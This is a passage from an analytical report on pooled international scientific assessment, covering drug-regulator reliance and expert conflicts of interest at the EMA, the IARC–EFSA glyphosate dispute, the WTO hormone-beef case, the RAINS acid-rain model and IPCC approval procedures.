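ZaZiBoNa also has no legal authority, so its recommendation is not an approval and each country still makes its own decision. Some countries have sent the company separate questions about the same product at different times. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* identifies this as a cause of delay that cancels part of the benefit of applying to several countries at once. Time saved on the scientific assessment can also be lost at the final authorisation step, which in the national procedures had a target of 14 days in South Africa but took more than 180 days in Mozambique.

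### Whether reliance builds local skill

Regulatory staff probably learn less from using another regulator's report than from helping to write one. Under the WHO procedure, national staff do not need to assess the whole file or inspect the factory, so they save time but get less practice. In a joint review, less experienced assessors can work through the evidence with colleagues from other countries.

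Zimbabwe's regulator joined the pilot of the WHO procedure in 2012, and its staff also took part in the WHO's own assessments and inspections. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* credits the WHO programme with improving their skills and speeding up Zimbabwe's review of a vaginal ring and a long-acting injection that help prevent HIV infection. This is encouraging, but the paper describes one country's experience and doesn't separate what staff learned by doing assessments from what they learned by reading the WHO's reports. Zimbabwe may also have joined early because its regulator was already more capable than most.

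Researchers could measure skill more directly by giving assessors a file with known faults before and after they join a scheme, and comparing their results with those of assessors who did not join. Even clear improvement might not last in countries that lose trained staff. For some products, even a highly skilled regulator may do better to rely on another body's report. An agency with five assessors gains little by repeating a sound WHO review of a common generic, and its assessors could instead look for fake medicines or local side effects.

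Since 2004 the EMA has worked with the WHO to assess medicines intended for use outside the EU. The scheme leaves some of the judgment to the countries concerned, whose regulators supply knowledge of the disease and how it spreads there. This arrangement suits medicines whose value depends on local conditions, as the AstraZeneca vaccine's did.

### Experts with ties to companies

Every expert who works for the EMA must declare any relevant interests, and the agency assesses the declaration before the expert can take part. The hard cases are specialists who know a disease well because they have tested medicines for it, often in trials that companies paid for. In a rare disease, nearly every qualified doctor may have worked on such a trial.

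Pooling experts across countries makes it easier to find some without conflicts of interest, but only if the field is large enough. If nine in ten specialists have a conflict, the EMA can expect to find about ten without one in a field of 100 European specialists, but only one or two in a field of 15, and those may not be the best.

Two companies went to court over this problem after the EU refused their medicines. One was the Spanish company PharmaMar, which had applied to sell Aplidin, a treatment for a blood cancer. PharmaMar said that the two lead assessors supported approval, but the Swedish and Danish members argued against them and the committee voted no. It also said that Australia had approved the drug based on the same trial (European Biotechnology's *EMA-Gate*). If so, two competent regulators disagreed about the same evidence, and patients and doctors in Europe could not have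 learned this from the EMA's single opinion.

PharmaMar challenged the impartiality of experts the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had consulted. In October 2020 the EU's General Court ruled in PharmaMar's favour, partly because the court treated a university hospital that employed one of the experts as a pharmaceutical company. Germany and Estonia appealed. A ban on employees of such hospitals would have excluded many of the doctors who treat rare diseases, and a small country like Estonia has few other experts to offer.

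The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) set that ruling aside. It said the EMA must reconcile its experts' impartiality with the public interest in the best possible scientific advice. But the Commission later accepted that one expert had a conflict more specific than their employment, as chief investigator in a trial of a rival product, and revoked its refusal. The General Court then closed the case and ordered the Commission to pay PharmaMar's costs, according to MedPath's *European Commission to Cover PharmaMar's Costs in Plitidepsin Case Against EMA*.

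The second case concerned Hopveus, D&A Pharma's treatment for alcohol dependence. The Commission refused to authorise it in July 2020, after the EMA had examined the application twice. D&A Pharma objected to the experts' ties to industry and to the EMA's use of a specially assembled group instead of its standing advisory group on psychiatry. The General Court rejected the company's complaint in 2022. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal.

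The judges applied a test called objective impartiality. A company must show that an expert's position would give an outsider a legitimate reason to doubt the expert's impartiality. It does not have to prove actual bias, which is rarely possible. Leading a trial of a rival medicine or advising its maker can create such a doubt, so the EMA's opinion may be invalid even if the expert was honest and gave sound advice.

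This rule soon affected other medicines. Citeline's *Conflicts Of Interest Delay Leqembi's EU Approval* reported that the Hopveus judgment had delayed the assessment of Leqembi, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and that this had never happened before. Such a delay harms patients if the medicine works. A lenient rule can also harm them, because a court may annul a decision years later and send a medicine back for another assessment.

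Lawsuits by companies are a check only on bias against the applicant. PharmaMar and D&A Pharma both complained that experts had ties to competitors, which could have led those experts to reject a good medicine. An expert with ties to the applicant might help a bad medicine onto the market, but the applicant would have no reason to sue.

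## Glyphosate and hormone-treated beef: disputes over data and experts

Pesticide makers, like drug makers, pay for most of the safety studies on their own products. In 2015 two groups of experts pooled from different countries reached opposite conclusions about glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller and the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup. In March, 17 scientists convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU's member states, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. EFSA worked from a draft that Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) had written and experts from other countries had reviewed.

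### Hazard, product and data

A hazard is a substance's ability to cause harm at some dose, and risk is the chance that it will cause harm at the doses people receive. IARC identifies only hazards, while EFSA assesses both.

EFSA's figures show how much hazard and risk can differ. In its most sensitive animal test, on rabbits, 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day did no harm. EFSA divided that by 100 to set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams for a person weighing 70 kilograms. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) reports that national authorities found residues in 6.3% of more than 10,000 food samples. The highest level was 19 milligrams per kilogram, in a sample of lentils. A 70-kilogram person would have to eat about 1.8 kilograms of those lentils every day to reach the limit. A government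 could therefore accept IARC's classification and still consider food safe, though farm workers may receive much higher doses.

The difference between hazard and risk does not explain the split, because EFSA also rejected the hazard finding. In 2017 and 2022, so did the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which assesses only hazard.

The two bodies also assessed different substances. IARC treats glyphosate and the products that contain it as one agent, while EFSA assesses the pure chemical and leaves the assessment of each product to the member states. Many products contain surfactants, which help the spray stick to leaves, and one family of surfactants is far more toxic to cells than glyphosate. In some laboratory tests, the products damaged DNA but pure glyphosate did not, so on DNA damage IARC could be right about the products and EFSA about the chemical. The difference in substances matters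 less for the evidence on cancer in animals, because the animal studies on which both bodies relied tested glyphosate alone.

IARC accepts only evidence that outsiders can examine. It used six company feeding studies for which other regulators had published summaries, plus one published rat study. EFSA had the companies' full reports and five more studies that it considered valid. Tarazona and colleagues, who worked for EFSA and BfR, argue that the extra studies made it easier to recognise chance results, because tumours that appeared in one study were missing from others.

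The critics read the extra studies differently. In *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, a 2016 commentary with 94 authors, Portier, Armstrong and colleagues found significant trends for kidney tumours in two of the unpublished mouse studies and for malignant lymphoma in two. Neither team was neutral, since Tarazona and colleagues were defending their own agencies' work and nine of Portier's co-authors had served in IARC's working group. Still, their exchange suggests that giving IARC the full reports might not have produced agreement.

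### Four mice

The two bodies disagreed about a 1993 study in which four groups of 50 male mice received 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day. Four mice in the highest-dose group developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and none in the other groups did.

A pairwise test compares the top group with the untreated one. If glyphosate had no effect and four of these 100 mice were going to develop the cancer anyway, the chance that all four would be in the treated group is:

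(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 5.9%

This is just above the conventional 5% threshold, so the result is not statistically significant. A trend test uses all four groups and asks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. The chance that all four tumours among 200 mice would fall in the top group is:

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.4%

The tumours in these four mice could be due to chance under the pairwise test, but they appear as a clear signal under the trend test. Neither calculation accounts for differences in how long the mice lived. IARC gave weight to the trend, while EFSA weighed it against the lack of a significant pairwise result and several other considerations.

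Portier and colleagues replied that trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours and that the guidelines BfR cited recommend them. A workshop report, *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, also traced the disagreement mainly to the animal evidence, rather than to the distinctions between hazard and risk or between the pure chemical and the commercial product. It noted that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had discounted trends in the same way, although its own guidelines accept a significant result in either test. Assessors who require significant results in both tests will miss more real carcinogens.

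EFSA's better argument comes from the other mouse studies.

| Year of study | Haemangiosarcoma, untreated males | At 810–1,000 mg/kg a day | Above 4,000 mg/kg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
| 1993 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | not tested |
| 1997 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| 2009 | 2 of 51 | 1 of 51 | not tested |

If glyphosate caused this cancer, the mice in the 1983 study that received almost five times as much should probably have developed it too. The result in four mice would be striking on its own, but it is less so because assessors may make hundreds of comparisons across a dozen studies, two sexes and many organs. Even if glyphosate were harmless, 200 comparisons at the 5% significance level would produce about ten false positives.

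EFSA also argued that some tumours appeared only above 4,000 milligrams, four times the recommended maximum, where general poisoning might have caused them. That argument does not apply to the four mice, for which EFSA relied partly on historical controls, the tumour rates in untreated animals from earlier experiments. Portier and colleagues objected that the one reference set BfR cited matched the mouse strain in only one of the studies, and that study came more than ten years later.

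Both bodies used the same studies of people. In some, farmers with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, were more likely to have used glyphosate than farmers without the disease. But a large American study that followed farmers over time estimated a relative risk of 1.1 for those who used glyphosate, with a range from 0.7 to 1.9, which is compatible with anything from a modest reduction to almost a doubling. IARC called the human evidence "limited", and most of EFSA's experts called it "very limited". Tarazona and colleagues think IARC took the association more seriously mainly because it had already accepted the evidence from animals and on DNA damage, so the dispute about mice affected how each body read the evidence about farmers.

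Later research has not ended the disagreement. A large American study of farm workers published in 2017 found no link between glyphosate and lymphoma, according to *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026). In June 2025 a team led by Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported several kinds of tumour in a study of 1,020 rats, at doses of 0.5 to 50 milligrams, which were too low for general poisoning to be a likely explanation. BfR noted that some of these tumours did not become more common as the dose rose, and asked for the raw data. In September 2026 ECHA decided that the study did not justify a new classification, and EFSA then had six months to assess the risk, according to G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei*. The EPA's updated assessment is due by the end of the year, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New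 Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026).

### Accusations against the company and the assessors

In 2017 a lawsuit in the United States made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee proposed that company staff write a paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names". The employee recalled that Monsanto had done the same with a review published in 2000. That review, by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. It was among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate.

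In July 2025, the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes became the first to formally ask the journal to retract the review, and it did so that November. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), the editor cited Monsanto's apparent role as an unnamed co-writer and the review's reliance on the company's unpublished studies. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the acknowledgements had properly described Monsanto's involvement. In 2017, Williams's college had found no evidence that he broke its rules on ghostwriting.

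In July 2026, 66 scientists called on the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that the editor identified no scientific error and that the studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors. They also cite a 2015 review by Helmut Greim that covered those studies and found no evidence of cancer. Greim is one of the 66, and Tarazona and colleagues describe the 2015 review as industry-sponsored, which weakens it as independent support.

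Another of the 66, the Finnish toxicologist Kai Savolainen, had also signed, with Portier, the 2016 commentary that called glyphosate a probable human carcinogen. A scientist can think both that glyphosate probably causes cancer and that the journal was wrong to retract the review, though Savolainen may also have changed sides.

The ghostwriting probably had little effect on the European conclusion, because EFSA and BfR had the original study reports and did not need a summary. Borgert and colleagues report EFSA's finding that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment, and ECHA also denied any effect in its *Response to your request for a statement regarding the EU assessment* (2017). Ghostwriting is more likely to influence a health authority with fewer toxicologists. New Zealand's 2024 guidelines for officials who investigate pesticide drift still cited the review as evidence of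 low acute toxicity, according to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*.

Critics also found that BfR's report contained passages from the companies' application. Greenpeace published the matching texts side by side and complained that Monsanto's view of independent research had entered an official evaluation. BfR's *European assessment of glyphosate was conducted with quality assurance and independently* (2017) rejected the charge and said that EFSA and ECHA had confirmed the procedure was correct. Assessors start from the company's application, so they may check a passage, agree with it and leave it in. But a reader cannot tell such a passage from one that BfR merely copied, and the report did not name its authors.

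### The adviser paid by plaintiffs' lawyers

Monsanto's defenders in turn accused Christopher Portier, the 2016 commentary's lead author. Portier had advised IARC's working group and later worked for lawyers suing Monsanto. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), a campaign group that Portier had helped, saw the contract and published its dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2015 | IARC's working group finishes its meeting |
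| about 26 March | a law firm contacts Portier |
| 29 March | Portier receives a draft contract, and signs it within days |
| September | Portier addresses the German parliament without mentioning the contract |
| late November | Portier and 96 other scientists criticise EFSA in an open letter that does not mention it either |
| early December | Portier tells European Commission officials |
| March 2016 | Portier discloses the work in a scientific journal |

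By June 2017 Portier had billed about $160,000, at $450 an hour. Given these dates, the payments came too late to influence IARC's classification. Because Portier had a part-time job at an environmental group, IARC had also limited Portier's role in advance to "invited specialist", who could answer the working group's questions but not draft its text. Monsanto's own observer reported that the meeting had followed the rules.

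The criticism of Portier's later conduct is much stronger, because he lobbied European officials for months without telling them about the contract. Corporate Europe Observatory accepts that this was wrong and reports his explanation that the lobbying was unpaid and seemed to need no disclosure. David Zaruk, a blogger who had attacked Portier, found that hard to believe of someone with decades in government science. Portier agreed at a 2018 trial that the contract would have been a conflict of interest if it had come before the meeting, according to a transcript published by the law firm Wisner Baum (2018).

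Anyone with the tumour counts from the mouse studies can repeat both statistical tests without trusting Monsanto or Portier, so the counts mattered more than either side's conflicts of interest. For years, however, the companies and EFSA kept most of the detailed results from the public.

### Access to the studies

EFSA had refused requests for the full studies, partly to protect the companies' commercial interests. Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner on toxic chemicals, and four members of the European Parliament challenged the refusals in the EU's General Court, which ruled for them in two judgments on 7 March 2019.

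The judgments depended on one EU rule, which presumes that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighs commercial secrecy. EFSA argued that a laboratory study of rats was not about emissions. The court replied that farmers release glyphosate into the environment whenever they use it, and that the public is entitled to know the size and possible effects of these releases. EFSA therefore could not withhold the studies merely because they were commercially valuable.

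Later that year the EU adopted a transparency law, Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021. EFSA now publishes the studies behind an application early in the assessment, when outsiders can still influence the result. Companies can keep some details secret, such as manufacturing processes, but they must tell EFSA about a study when they commission it, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. In exceptional cases the European Commission can pay for its own study to check a disputed finding. Much of the law was a response to complaints about glyphosate, but the companies had applied for the chemical's latest renewal in December 2019, before the new rules took effect.

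Access to raw data helps outsiders find errors, but it doesn't by itself produce agreement. Portier had already used raw data that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from EFSA, and in May 2017 he told the Commission's president that EFSA and ECHA had overlooked several tumours. The agencies replied in July and kept their conclusions. Publishing data also does little for a country with nobody qualified to reanalyse a two-year rat study, unless foreign scientists do so and publish their findings.

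### The votes of 2017 and 2023

EFSA assesses glyphosate, but governments vote on whether to approve it. Approval needs 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. On 27 November 2017, 18 of the 28 countries voted to renew the approval for five years. Nine, including France and Italy, voted against, and Portugal abstained. The 18 represented just under 66% of the population, so the renewal would have failed without Germany's vote.

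Germany's vote had little to do with toxicology. Its agriculture minister voted in favour over the environment minister's objections, although government rules called for abstention when ministers disagreed. The European Parliament had opposed the decision and wanted approvals based on published, peer-reviewed studies by independent scientists, according to *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides*.

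For the next renewal, the EU replaced Germany as sole lead assessor with a group from France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden. EFSA published drafts along the way and, in its explanation of the assessment, called it the most comprehensive and transparent that it and the member states had carried out for a pesticide. In July 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern but listed gaps in the data.

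EU governments were still divided in November 2023, when neither supporters nor opponents of renewing glyphosate's approval for ten years reached the required majority. Germany, Italy and France abstained, although France had helped to write the assessment. EU rules then left the decision to the Commission, which renewed the approval until December 2033.

A government could accept EFSA's view on whether glyphosate causes cancer and still vote against it. EFSA had reached no firm conclusion about glyphosate's effects on biodiversity, for example, and some governments wanted farmers to use fewer pesticides in general. Germany moved from support to abstention after a change of government, while the official conclusion on cancer stayed the same. Better access to the evidence had little visible effect on the votes.

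### The hormone dispute and the two experts

An earlier dispute, over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, was about who may judge the science. Europe had banned such beef in the 1980s. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a country set stricter food standards than international ones if it bases them on a risk assessment. In 1998 the WTO ruled that the European Communities (EC), which represented the EU at the WTO, had not done so. The next year the United States and Canada imposed sanctions on European goods with the WTO's permission. The EC commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific committee issued three opinions, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. In 2003 the EC adopted a new ban based on this work and argued that the sanctions should end.

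The committee's opinions contradicted those of JECFA, a group of experts convened by two UN agencies, which had found hormone residues safe at the levels that good farming practice would leave. A WTO panel of trade specialists had to decide whether the European assessment was adequate. It took advice from scientists, two of whom, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had taken part in JECFA's evaluations. WTO's *Report of the Panel* (2017) records the EC's complaint that Boisseau's answers ignored what toxicologists had learned since JECFA's reports. The panel ruled against the EC.

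In October 2008 the WTO's highest court, the Appellate Body, overturned that result in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute*. The European assessment had explicitly rejected JECFA's evaluations, so the panel had in effect asked two of JECFA's scientists to judge criticism of their own work. As in the EU drug cases, the judges had to find only that each man's part in the disputed evaluation gave the EC good reason to doubt his impartiality, not that he was biased. Because trade specialists depend heavily on their scientific advisers, these doubts made the whole panel's judgment unfair.

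The United States had argued in a submission from its trade office, USTR, that the choice of experts did not violate the EC's rights. The EC welcomed the ruling as one of the most important the judges had made, according to WTO (2008).

The principle is hard to apply in a small field because it can exclude the leading experts on both sides. The ruling bars scientists who worked on JECFA's evaluations from judging the European assessment, and the same reasoning would bar those who helped write the European opinions. The same few experts also appear in successive disputes. Boobis, for example, later co-wrote a defence of another UN expert group's assessment of glyphosate.

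Under partial recusal, which IARC used with Portier, scientists from a neighbouring field would do the judging. They would know less about hormones, but the Appellate Body had made the panel's task easier. It held that a panel should decide only whether a risk assessment rests on coherent reasoning and respectable science, even if that science is a minority view, and not whether the assessment is correct. A competent toxicologist can check that without being a leading authority on oestradiol.

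The judges threw out the panel's findings but lacked the facts to decide whether the new ban was justified. The ruling therefore left the scientific question open, and both the ban and the sanctions stayed in place. Under a 2009 deal, Europe agreed to admit more American beef from untreated cattle duty-free and the United States began to lift its sanctions, though neither side changed its view of the hormones.

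## Acid rain and climate change: shared models and reports behind treaties

Different groups of experts gave governments competing assessments of glyphosate and hormones. European governments negotiating over acid rain instead built up one shared set of measurements, and later used one computer model to divide the pollution cuts among themselves.

In 1968 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that sulphur from Britain and central Europe was making Scandinavian rain acidic and harming fish and lakes. Most western European governments doubted that their emissions could do damage so far away. Countries also had unequal stakes in the issue. According to *Case Study*, an MIT lecture by Selin (2013), less than a tenth of the sulphur that fell on Norway in the 1980s came from Norway itself, while 83% of the sulphur that fell on Britain was British. Norway could therefore do little about its acid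 rain without a treaty, while Britain could clean up most of its own alone.

### Measuring where the sulphur went

In 1972, eleven western countries, including Britain, West Germany and Norway, began a joint study of how air pollution moves. According to *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), the study found that emissions in one country measurably affected the air and rain in others, and that western Europe could not solve the problem without the Eastern bloc. Both blocs were looking for something uncontroversial to cooperate on, and in 1979 they signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. The convention set no targets but took over the measuring programme, by then called EMEP.

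EMEP combines national emission figures, measurements of air and rain, and a model of how the wind carries pollutants. By the mid-1990s it had about 100 stations in 33 countries and three coordinating centres, two in Oslo and one in Moscow. *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad 1996) reports that members shared the cost, about $1.9 million in 1995, under a separate agreement. Norway had an obvious interest in showing that foreign sulphur was reaching its lakes, so the Soviet centre probably made the findings more credible. The programme still depended partly on governments for its data, which had gaps because some governments failed to report their emissions and southern Europe had too few stations.

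By the early 1980s the evidence had mostly settled whether sulphur travelled that far, but countries still disagreed over policy. Twenty-one countries agreed in 1985 to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993, but Britain, Poland and Spain, which together produced about 23% of Europe's emissions, refused to sign.

*Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that the 30% sulphur cut was a political compromise, which negotiators reached without an integrated model. A uniform cut ignores where the sulphur falls, though a tonne does more harm to a sensitive Norwegian lake than to limestone, which neutralises acid.

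### How RAINS divides the cuts

The RAINS model replaced this approach. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, which was funded by scientific organisations in both East and West, began developing the model in 1983. RAINS first estimates each country's emissions from its expected energy use, then calculates the cost of reducing them, for example by burning cleaner fuel or removing sulphur from chimney gases. It uses EMEP's results to estimate where the remaining sulphur would land. Finally, it compares the amount landing in each place with the critical load, the most that an ecosystem can absorb each year without long-term damage.

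Users can enter a plan and see its effects, or set a limit for each place and ask for the cheapest plan that meets it. Let *x*ᵢ be the cut by country *i*, *c*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) its cost, *a*ᵢⱼ the share of country *i*'s emissions that reaches site *j*, and *r*ⱼ the reduction that the site needs. The model then looks for the cuts that

minimise Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ), provided that Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ ≥ *r*ⱼ at every site *j*.

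*Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution* (Førsund, 1999) describes a version with 38 sources, mostly countries, and about 700 sites, each 150 by 150 kilometres.

For example, two countries might pollute a site that must receive 10 fewer units. The site receives 0.4 of each unit Country A emits and 0.5 of each unit Country B emits. Cutting emissions by one unit costs 1 in Country A and 3 in Country B.

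| Plan | Cut by A | Cut by B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does everything | 10 / 0.4 = 25 | 0 | 25 |
| B does everything | 0 | 10 / 0.5 = 20 | 60 |
| Equal cuts | 11.1 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

The cheapest plan is for A to do everything, even though each unit from B does more harm at the site. Keeping one unit away from the site costs 1/0.4 = 2.5 for A and 3/0.5 = 6 for B.

The model's answer depends on the costs A reports. If A claimed a cost of 2.5 per unit cut, its cost at the site would appear to be 6.25, slightly more than B's. The model would then assign all the cuts to B, at a cost of 60, and A would pay nothing. Even if A is honest, the cheapest plan makes it pay the whole 25, perhaps to protect a lake in B. The model finds the lowest total cost but does not determine who should pay it.

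In this example, errors about the wind are more likely to make the planned cut too small than to put it in the wrong place. Førsund cites an estimate that variable weather makes the transfer figures uncertain by 9–15%. If 0.34 of A's emissions reach the site rather than 0.4, A's cut of 25 units keeps only 8.5 units from the site instead of 10. A would still be the cheaper place to cut unless its true figure were below about 0.17.

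### The 1994 sulphur protocol

Negotiators first considered a uniform cut of 60%. *Strategies for reducing sulfur dioxide emissions in Europe* (Amann, Bertok and colleagues, 1992) describes 11 alternatives from IIASA, which a working group under the convention discussed in June 1992. Keeping every ecosystem below its critical load was not feasible, so the negotiators settled on closing 60% of the gap between current pollution and the critical loads. Selin's lecture compares this plan with the protocol that governments signed in Oslo in June 1994.

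| Plan | Cut in emissions from 1980 | Annual cost, billion Deutschmarks | Ecosystem area protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' existing plans | 29% | 15 | 78% |
| Uniform 60% cut | 58% | 34 | 86% |
| RAINS plan closing 60% of the gap | 59% | 26 | 93% |
| Protocol as signed | 53% | 29 | 90% |
| Best available technology everywhere | 83% | 82 | 97% |

The protocol removed less sulphur than a uniform cut would have, but it protected more land and cost 5 billion marks a year less, which is good evidence that the model improved the agreement. Hordijk and Amann, who had both led work on RAINS, wrote in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (2007) that governments adopted its plan "with minor alterations". But those alterations cost 3 billion marks a year and left 10% of the ecosystem area unprotected instead of 7%.

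Governments departed from the model mainly by choosing cuts and dates that they could accept at home. In December 1993 Britain offered to cut its emissions by 70% by 2005 and was willing in principle to aim for 80% by 2010, according to Hansard (1993), the record of Parliament. Its final obligations were these two cuts plus a 50% cut by 2000 (Hansard, 1994). The model's plan was for 2000, so Britain gained up to ten more years.

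Some of the largest promises added little to what countries already intended. Down To Earth's *Ban on brimstone* (1994) reported promised cuts of 87% for Germany and 80% for Austria, Finland, Denmark and Sweden. Two years earlier, according to figures from Amann and colleagues, Austria and Finland were already planning to cut by 80%, and both western and eastern Germany by at least 84%. Denmark had planned to cut by only 61%, so its promise was a substantial increase.

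### Why governments trusted the model

Hordijk and Amann think trust came partly from IIASA's position between the blocs. A model built only by Swedes or only by Russians would have aroused suspicion. IIASA's staff also went through the input data with each country and published it. Selin, drawing on a 1999 study by Willemijn Tuinstra, adds that countries supplied data themselves and that the modellers worked closely with negotiators, who could compare RAINS with two other models.

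Interviews with delegates in 1998 support part of this account. Before the 1985 agreement, governments had stalled by pointing to scientific uncertainty. By 1994, according to Selin, they were arguing about modelling methods and the remaining uncertainties instead of the basic facts. But most of the evidence comes from people who took part. Sliggers and Kakebeeke's book, to which nearly 60 insiders contributed, concedes that it may not be impartial.

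According to Patt's *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, policymakers considered weighing the costs of pollution cuts against their benefits in money, but found the results of little use. They turned instead to critical loads, which seemed more scientific and less dependent on values. Patt found that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political choices, which policymakers overlooked because they wanted to act quickly. For instance, someone still had to decide that closing 60% of the gap was enough. Governments may therefore have trusted the model partly because they underestimated how many value judgments it contained.

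Countries also learned from taking part. Førsund thinks that many governments fully worked out their own pollution costs only because they had to supply them for the negotiations. For a small country, this knowledge may be worth as much as the model's results, since its officials can use the same data at home.

### How much the treaties reduced emissions

Every country that joined the 1985 protocol met its target, and together they cut emissions by about 48%, but this does not show that the protocol caused the cuts. Norway had already cut its emissions by 30% when it signed, and part of its later reduction came from closing unprofitable copper mines. Britain refused to sign and still cut its emissions by 37%. Wettestad looked closely at four countries and concluded that the convention and the protocol probably explained little of the fall in emissions.

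*Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011) compared European countries that had ratified the sulphur protocols with those that had not, using data on 30 countries from 1960 to 2002. It found no significant effect of either the 1985 or the 1994 protocol.

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, concluded that the first sulphur protocol reduced emissions, contrary to earlier research. Isaksen compared each member with a "synthetic" country, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose combined emissions had previously followed the same path. In 1990, members emitted on average 22% less sulphur than their synthetic counterparts. Isaksen argues that earlier researchers missed this because they allowed each country its own long-term trend, which absorbed most of the protocol's effect.

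Isaksen's result depends on counting from 1980, the protocol's baseline year. Counting from 1987, when the protocol took effect, leaves only a small and insignificant difference. Countries may have started cutting emissions early because they expected an agreement, in which case 1980 is the right year. But Isaksen acknowledges that countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to join. The study also leaves out Germany and the former Soviet Union, two of the biggest polluters, because the upheavals after 1989 would have distorted the comparison.

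Isaksen did not test the 1994 protocol. Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, compared the protocol's targets with their estimates of the cuts governments would have made in their own interest without a treaty, and found that the targets were not much more ambitious. The best evidence that a sulphur treaty reduced emissions therefore concerns the one that governments negotiated without RAINS. The model's clearest contribution was to spread the cuts more sensibly, and it may have done little to make them larger.

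### The climate panel

RAINS gave negotiators a figure for each country. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the founders of the AI panels drew on, gives governments a shared account of the science and leaves them to decide the figures. Two UN agencies set it up in 1988. Hundreds of unpaid scientists review published work for the panel, which does no research of its own, and outside experts and governments comment on their drafts.

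Governments accept the chapters of an IPCC report as a whole but approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Any government can object to a sentence, and the session continues until none does. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. Having approved every line, a government can hardly dismiss the summary later as the opinion of foreign scientists.

Governments can remove material they dislike from the summaries they approve line by line. In Berlin in April 2014, they removed figures showing emissions by countries grouped by income, because these might affect negotiations over who should cut emissions. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. Line-by-line approval also favours large delegations. The session in Interlaken in March 2023 overran by two days, and some delegates from poorer countries had to leave before it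 ended.

Government approval did not prevent a serious error in a chapter. The 2007 assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and in January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate had no sound basis. The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. That August, the council concluded that the process was successful overall but that authors and editors had not dealt properly with reviewers' doubts about the glaciers. It recommended stronger editors, clearer rules for using unpublished sources and describing uncertainty, a shorter term for the chair, and a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC had never had.

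The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011. That month it publicised a scenario in which renewable sources supplied nearly 80% of the world's energy by 2050. Sven Teske of Greenpeace had co-written the study behind the scenario and was a lead author of the IPCC chapter that assessed it.

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy covers the panel's leaders, authors and editors, who must disclose interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. It treats strong opinions separately, as a bias that the IPCC should balance by choosing authors with different views. In exceptional cases, a person with a conflict that cannot be removed may still contribute if nobody else could and the IPCC can manage the conflict.

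Scientists from developing countries and former communist economies made up 37% of authors and editors for the IPCC's fifth assessment, 44% for the sixth and about half for the seventh, which is under way. This category includes China, India and Brazil, so the figures are a poor measure of small states' participation. Small island states have had more visible influence on the questions the panel answers. They pressed for the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement of 2015, and governments then asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming.

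### Same findings, different policies

Governments approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" it. Governments that accept the IPCC's findings also choose different policies. In 2020 Denmark cancelled future licensing rounds for oil and gas in the North Sea, while Norway kept awarding licences. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France planned new ones.

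Governments may disagree because their interests differ. Norway earns far more from oil than Denmark does, and Saudi Arabia would lose more than most countries from a rapid fall in demand. Differing interests explain the positions of oil exporters well, but not the disagreement between France and Germany over nuclear power, which has more to do with public attitudes to its risks.

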